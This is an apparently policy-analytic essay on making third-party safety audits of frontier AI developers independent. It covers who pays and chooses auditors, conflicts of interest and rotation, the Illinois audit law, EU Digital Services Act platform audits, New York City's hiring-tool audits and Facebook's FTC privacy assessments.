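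Under the compulsory liability insurance that AI Frontiers proposes, an insurer paying for an audit would have a financial reason to want it to be accurate, because underestimating the danger would lose the insurer its own capital when claims arrived. The insurer would want the audit before setting a price, and could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them.

The idea has a good precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations to this association. But a boiler explosion is a local accident, and an insurer of many boilers can learn from experience how often they explode.

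An insurer has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do far more damage than it would have to pay for. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $1 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though the total expected damage is $100 million a year.

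Raising the limit helps only as far as insurers have the capital to pay. Koivula and Tlaie favour lower premiums for audited companies, but think the global nature of AI risk makes this difficult and that insurance would need strong liability laws behind it. Insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Competition is another weakness, because a developer could look for the insurer with the least demanding auditor. That insurer might collect premiums for years before its mistake became expensive.

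Insurance therefore looks most promising for common, limited harms, such as faulty code or bad advice to customers. For catastrophic risks, a compulsory levy is better, provided the body spending the money is independent of both developers and auditors.

### Why money is not the main constraint

The leading developers could easily afford $30 million, but it might be difficult to spend well. At about $460,000 per employee per year, the rate implied by AVERI's target, it would support about 65 people for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. A new fund would have to take many of its auditors from organisations that already do this work, or train people who have never done it. It would also have to compete with the developers, whose job offers, Kahn notes,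 often draw away people with the right skills.

Auditors also need the authority to obtain evidence. METR takes no payment from developers but sees only what they agree to show it. A levy would pay for an auditor's time but would not give the auditor a right to enter a developer's premises. The main constraints are therefore the shortage of qualified people without ties to developers and the lack of a body with the power to appoint auditors and obtain evidence for them.

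### Consulting, and what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act says

Changing who pays the auditor would leave several other threats to its independence in place. The most familiar is consulting, since an auditor that also sells advice to a developer may judge it leniently to protect those sales.

ForHumanity's manual forbids a certifying firm from providing an audit client with "additional services of any kind". It supports this rule by citing "The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2001", which it says bars an auditor from receiving anything from the client except reasonable audit fees.

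The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on 30 July 2002, restricts "a number of other services" that auditors may sell to audit clients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*. The Act bans particular services, such as bookkeeping, and permits others, including tax advice, if the company's audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit) approves them in advance.

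ForHumanity's rule is therefore stricter than the law it cites. That may be an advantage, since a complete ban is easier to enforce than a list with exceptions, which consultants could easily evade by renaming a service. But American accounting doesn't show that a complete ban is practical, because large accounting firms still sell some other services to the companies they audit. They might be reluctant to give those up for a small market in AI audits.

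### Jobs and shares

An auditor may hope to work for the developer or may have recently left it. Either could affect the audit, even without a bribe. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a person who has left one side may not work for the other. Brundage and colleagues want such periods to apply both to auditors who move to developers and to developers' staff who become auditors.

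Making engineers wait two years before auditing a former employer would have serious drawbacks in a field with few experts, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. By the time they returned, the developer's systems would have changed almost completely. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees may do narrow technical work as subcontractors but can't lead the audit. A former employee could, for example, explain how the developer's logs work while somebody else decided whether the developer had passed.

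Shares are a related problem because many AI experts own part of a company they have worked for. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer and require other team members to disclose theirs. Illinois will go further by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developers they audit. People often can't sell shares in a private company quickly, so some candidates would have to wait before joining an audit. Index funds are harder to handle because an ordinary pension may include small stakes in almost every large technology company. Financial auditors already have rules for indirect holdings that AI auditors could adapt.

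Disclosure is the weakest of these protections. Readers may learn that an auditor owns $500,000 of a developer's shares, but they can't work out how much that changed the verdict.

### Access and control over publication

An evaluator that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put evaluators under implicit pressure to soften their findings. Unpaid reviewers face the same pressure, and it may be worse for a small non-profit whose reputation and fundraising depend on exclusive access to models.

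Standard contracts would help by setting the terms of the auditor's access before it finds anything. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for pre-release tests, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends a baseline for other agreements. But a developer can still decline to renew a contract when it ends, so only a legal right of access would fully remove the threat that the auditor will be shut out.

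Developers can also influence what the public reads. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The board and some regulators would receive the full report, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. This would protect real secrets and let the auditor object to a misleading summary. The arrangement would work better if the auditor could publish its refusal to attest. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

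### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The most direct way to stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor is to take the choice away from it. Where the law leaves the choice to the developer, publicity can help. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and latest conclusions. If a developer replaced its auditor a month after a critical report, everyone could see it. The tracker would be more useful if the developer and the auditor also had to explain the change.

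An unusually low price is another warning sign. In Gujarat, factories paid auditors less than it cost to take the measurements. If an auditor offered a moderate-assurance audit for $100,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate by Brundage and colleagues, the overseer should ask which parts of the work the auditor planned to skip.

Some professions also limit the share of a firm's annual fees that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor with no other business and equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. But if three auditors shared ten developers, an average client would supply 30% of an auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could rely less on each developer by working for banks or hospitals that use AI, as long as this didn't leave it short of people who understand frontier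 models.

### Familiarity and compulsory rotation

After several years with the same developer, an auditor may begin to share its assumptions, even without being dishonest. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can still make a large difference, although auditors who visited a factory three times a year may not have been very close to its managers.

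Compulsory rotation forces a company to change auditors after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie want it for AI and cite the rules for companies listed in the United Kingdom. In the United States, three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of compulsory rotation during the debates over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress rejected it and required only that the individual partners in charge of an audit rotate, so an audit firm could keep its client.

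Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row with the same factory, yet auditors were still falsifying more than a quarter of their readings. The experiment didn't test this rotation rule, and the reports might have been even worse without it. But the rule wasn't enough, probably because factories still chose the replacement, so an auditor who had to leave one factory needed a reputation for leniency to get hired by the next.

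Rotation also loses the knowledge an auditor has built up about a developer. A new auditor may spend its first months learning how the developer stores its logs and who actually approves releases, and it is easier to mislead during that time. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor at their third assurance level to stay for several years, which frequent rotation would prevent. And with only three qualified firms, a developer would soon return to one it had used before.

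Changing the lead auditor every few years while keeping the firm would preserve some of that knowledge, but the firm would still want to keep the client. It would be better for an outside body to appoint the firm for a single fixed term of perhaps four years. The developer couldn't dismiss the firm early or reappoint it afterwards, so the firm would have less to gain from pleasing the developer. In the firm's last year, the next auditor could work alongside it and repeat some of its tests. The new auditor would learn some of what the old firm knew and, as a competitor, would have no reason to protect the old firm when checking its work.

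## What makes developers submit, and what required audits have found

A guaranteed fee and a fixed term are of little use to an auditor if the developer can refuse to take part. Someone has to be able to impose consequences for refusal, and Falco and colleagues named insurers, courts and government agencies as candidates. Large customers and investors could also insist on an audit before they buy or invest.

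### Who could make a developer submit

Insurers could refuse to cover any automated system that has not been audited, and since most companies rely on insurance, audits would then spread without a new law. An insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is and who would be responsible for it, which is hard with automated systems. Falco and colleagues imagine a garage that repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre and disturbs its sensors, so that the car later crashes. An audit that included the car's operating records would help the insurer trace the cause.

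Pressure from insurers is still weak in 2026. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks, and an insurer that won't cover a risk can't set conditions for covering it. The largest developers can also afford to bear many losses themselves.

Courts put pressure on developers when an injured person sues and a judge or jury asks whether the developer took reasonable care. A court could decide that reasonable care includes an independent audit, even if few developers had bought one. An American appeals court reasoned this way in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners didn't supply radios.

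But courts act after the harm, and a ruling can take years. People have sued AI developers (the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, for example), but an audit is not yet an established part of a developer's duty of care. Falco and colleagues also suggest paying victims without proof of fault, as workers' compensation does, so that developers could record their mistakes in an audit without fearing a lawsuit. That would make developers more candid in audits, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to buy them.

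Agencies have the strongest powers, since they can fine a company or close it down. In 2021 Falco and colleagues preferred to start with incentives, such as tax benefits for audited companies, while regulators learned about the risks. The European Union now requires yearly audits of large online platforms, and Illinois will require them of large AI developers from 2028. The six companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors have made a faster start, but they can leave that agreement more easily than they could ignore a statute.

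Government purchasing already forces some technology companies to accept outside assessors. A company that wants to sell cloud services to US federal agencies generally has to pass a security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP, and it usually hires an accredited firm to carry it out. This applies to AI developers that sell their models as a cloud service. The assessor checks whether the service protects the government's data, but not whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. A government could require that check too, though a developer that didn't need its business could ignore the requirement.

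Investors did much to spread financial audits before the law required them, but they have less reason to demand safety audits. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, even if the developer's model injures thousands of strangers, and releasing the model sooner may raise that value. There is little public evidence that investors have made a safety audit a condition of funding a frontier developer.

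### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. The bill, SB 315, had passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a very capable model with investors' money but earned little would not need an audit.

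Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will presumably grow more slowly, since developers tend to train several models each.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. Under that section, the developer has to:

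- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it handles ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights and risks from internal use
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

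A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The audit would not cover a hiring model that unfairly rejected 100,000 people.

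Some of the Act's own requirements would also fall outside the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the audit clause refers only to "this Section". The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would look at how the developer handles incidents only as far as the developer's framework covers it.

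The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though frontier AI still lacks detailed criteria to audit against. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

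The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents. METR has no such legal right to evidence. However, the developer may make the auditor work on the developer's premises and forbid it to copy or keep documents. The Act also refers to "materials" without mentioning access to the models, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether the auditor may run its own tests.

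The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit methods. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy that omits trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state also receives the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may know little more about the audit than the public does.

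The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty applies to developers that skip the audit or break their own frameworks, so an auditor who reports a serious deviation gives the attorney general initial evidence for a case. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers, and Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost at least about that much. A developer might therefore lose little by refusing once, though refusing every year would be more expensive and much more embarrassing.

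### How the Illinois audit differs from the proposals

| | ForHumanity | AVERI | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer at first, with other models to follow | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer at first | The developer |
| Who approves auditors | ForHumanity, and in some countries a national accreditation body | An accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" | Nobody |
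| What the auditor judges against | ForHumanity's criteria | Laws, standards, the company's promises and expert judgement | One section of the Act and the developer's own framework |
| Can the auditor also advise the developer? | Not within the same 12 months | Proposals aim to limit conflicts of interest | The Act has no express ban |
| What the public sees | A certificate; failures can stay confidential | A summary that the auditor attests is fair | A summary and a redacted report, whatever the result |

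The Illinois Act does better than ForHumanity on publication, because a developer can't hide a bad result, but it lacks most of the other protections that the proposals rely on. No official checks an auditor's competence before the audit starts. The attorney general could argue that a developer had hired an unqualified auditor, but only after the audit was over. The penalties apply only to developers, so a careless auditor would face no fine under the Act.

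The Act has no accreditation rule for auditors, which may be sensible for the first few years because there are so few of them. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence, and advises developers to start looking for an auditor early. That advice is practical, but it means developers will decide which auditors are first to gain experience with these audits.

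The most serious limitation is that each developer writes most of the standard it is audited against. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said that a company could do everything in its framework and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". A developer that expected to break a promise could also weaken it first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

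The trade association TechNet made nearly the opposite complaint. Its representative objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection would be strong against a law that had auditors decide whether a model was safe, but it is weaker here because checking whether a company did what it said it would do takes less judgement. The narrow scope makes the audit easier to do well, though a good result is less informative.

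### California, New York and the European code

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment", and a developer that makes very little use of third parties can comply by saying so.

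MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* indicates that advocates had pushed for audits before the earlier laws passed without them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Illinois's law may influence what Congress does. All three states let a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires independent audits at least as rigorous as its own. Developers therefore couldn't avoid the audit by choosing a weaker federal standard, but Congress could still override the state law.

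The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign. For models that may pose systemic risks, signatories promise to test the models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release.

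The commitment to outside testing has two exceptions. A developer can skip the tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply in many cases.

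The European evaluator examines what a model can do, and the Illinois auditor examines whether the company kept its promises. A developer subject to both regimes will have had outsiders examine each of these. Brundage and colleagues recommend that one auditor assess the two together, but neither regime requires this.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

No American state has yet received a compulsory audit of an AI developer, so the best evidence about such audits comes from other technology companies. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated for reaching 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that designation is based on size and is not a finding of wrongdoing. A designated company must assess the serious risks its service creates,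 such as harm to children or the spread of illegal content, and undergo an independent audit every year.

The Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Judging by how long the first audits of earlier additions took, the first published audit of ChatGPT is unlikely before late 2027. The auditor will check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the DSA, which are different from the catastrophic risks that Illinois is concerned with.

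The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. The companies chose their auditors.

Auditors reviewing the duty to assess and reduce serious risks mostly checked paperwork, such as whether a company had a documented process and had matched each risk with a remedy. For example, a platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. According to Albert, they didn't say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment, which would have meant deciding what counts as critical.

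Auditors also withheld their opinions where the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised its members to do this in many cases, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore got no opinion on how they managed serious risks. The concern about missing evidence has some merit, but auditors can state which evidence they examined and base a conclusion on it. If they withhold an opinion, the public gets no audit on the questions that worry the regulator most. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over sales of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

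X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation, and was the only auditor in the first round to find that a company had failed in its duties to manage serious risks. X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced that assessment.

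A company is supposed to fix the faults an audit finds. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes a process in which the company then reports on what it did and undergoes another evaluation. However, the DSA lets a company reject a recommendation if it explains why and sets out any alternative measures. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on serious risks, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

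The overall results look better in the second round. KPMG, which does some of these audits itself, counted the opinions in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
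| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Some of the improvement is probably real, since platforms had a year to fix what auditors had found. But the percentages for individual duties exclude those on which auditors withheld an opinion. Suppose auditors judge 100 duties and find 11 failures, then withhold an opinion on five of those 11 the next year. The failure rate drops to about 6% even though no platform has improved. X's change of auditor had this kind of effect, though it is unclear how much withheld opinions contributed to the overall drop.

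The overall opinions are even less informative. About five in six services received a negative opinion in both rounds, because failing a single duty is generally enough. Users can't tell from the opinion alone whether a service had one late notice or dozens of failures. ForHumanity's rule that a company fails if it misses any SHALL requirement could cause the same problem, unless auditors publish the details.

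Auditors did find many faults where the duty was specific. When somebody reports illegal content, a platform has to tell them promptly what it decided and how to challenge the decision. According to KPMG, 43% of second-round audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. An auditor can test compliance by checking the dates and wording in a sample of complaints, but no such test exists for whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate.

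Clearer guidance from the regulator may help with the vaguer duties. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies compared their own practices with them in the third round, which began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, contrast this with the year before. Snapchat, for example, added risks about criminals recruiting children. The Commission also issued guidelines on elections in 2024, but the civil-liberties group Liberties found no meaningful change between the first and second sets of risk reports in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and civic debate.

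FTI also audits Pornhub, and in the third round it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning. An auditor can evidently criticise a client and keep the job, though two critical audits did not change the company's policy.

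Publication has mostly worked, since outsiders can compare auditors and notice when a company replaces one, although a few services have been late with their reports. However, the rules on serious risks are vague and companies can choose a more cautious auditor, weaknesses that Illinois shares. A third weakness is that the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions, as Albert reported in December 2025.

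### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires a much narrower audit. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the share of the group's candidates that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 60% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, which is what ForHumanity hopes yes-or-no rules will achieve. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a result of 0.5 and keep using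 the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

Few employers have posted audit results or notices about the tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit results from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

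The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the city's rules cover only tools that largely replace human judgement, for example by giving a score that outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. If it decides that a recruiter has the final say, it can skip the audit without telling anyone. Wright, Muenster and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

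The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. The responsible department received only two in two years, according to a December 2025 report on the city's enforcement by the state comptroller's office. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

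Relying on complaints made little sense because a rejected applicant who sees no notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. The employers that ignored the law most completely were therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. The penalties were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

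The calculation held up reasonably well. The law failed on scope, because employers could privately decide that it didn't apply to them, and on enforcement. Illinois avoids the scope problem because revenue and computing power are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relies on a score. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered. With only a few names on the list, a missing audit should be obvious.

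### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling people they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and the final order required it to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), but an FTC official had to approve the choice.

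PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. It did not mention that in December 2015 Facebook had learned from a newspaper that an academic's quiz app had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Only about 270,000 people had installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app might have affected up to 87 million people. The public learned the scale of the affair from the press in March 2018.

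This was partly because, under the order, Facebook designed its own privacy programme and PwC assessed whether the controls Facebook had described were in place and working. If the programme didn't adequately cover what outside apps did with people's data, the assessment could miss the problem too. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments relied too heavily on what a company's managers told the assessor. The FTC released only redacted versions of the assessments, so outsiders had little chance of spotting the gaps.

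The same weakness could affect audits in Illinois, where the auditor will judge a developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote. Accreditation might not have helped in Facebook's case, because PwC was an experienced firm that the FTC had approved.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion and rewrote the terms of the company's assessments. The assessor must now gather and test evidence itself and may not rely mainly on statements from management. It also reports to a committee of independent board members. The company still pays the assessor but may not mislead it, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

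The new assessor was much more critical, even though Meta was paying it. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had identified gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Meta disputed the FTC's case. The new order also gave Meta more duties that it could breach, and a different firm did the assessment, so the change can't all be attributed to the stricter rules on evidence.
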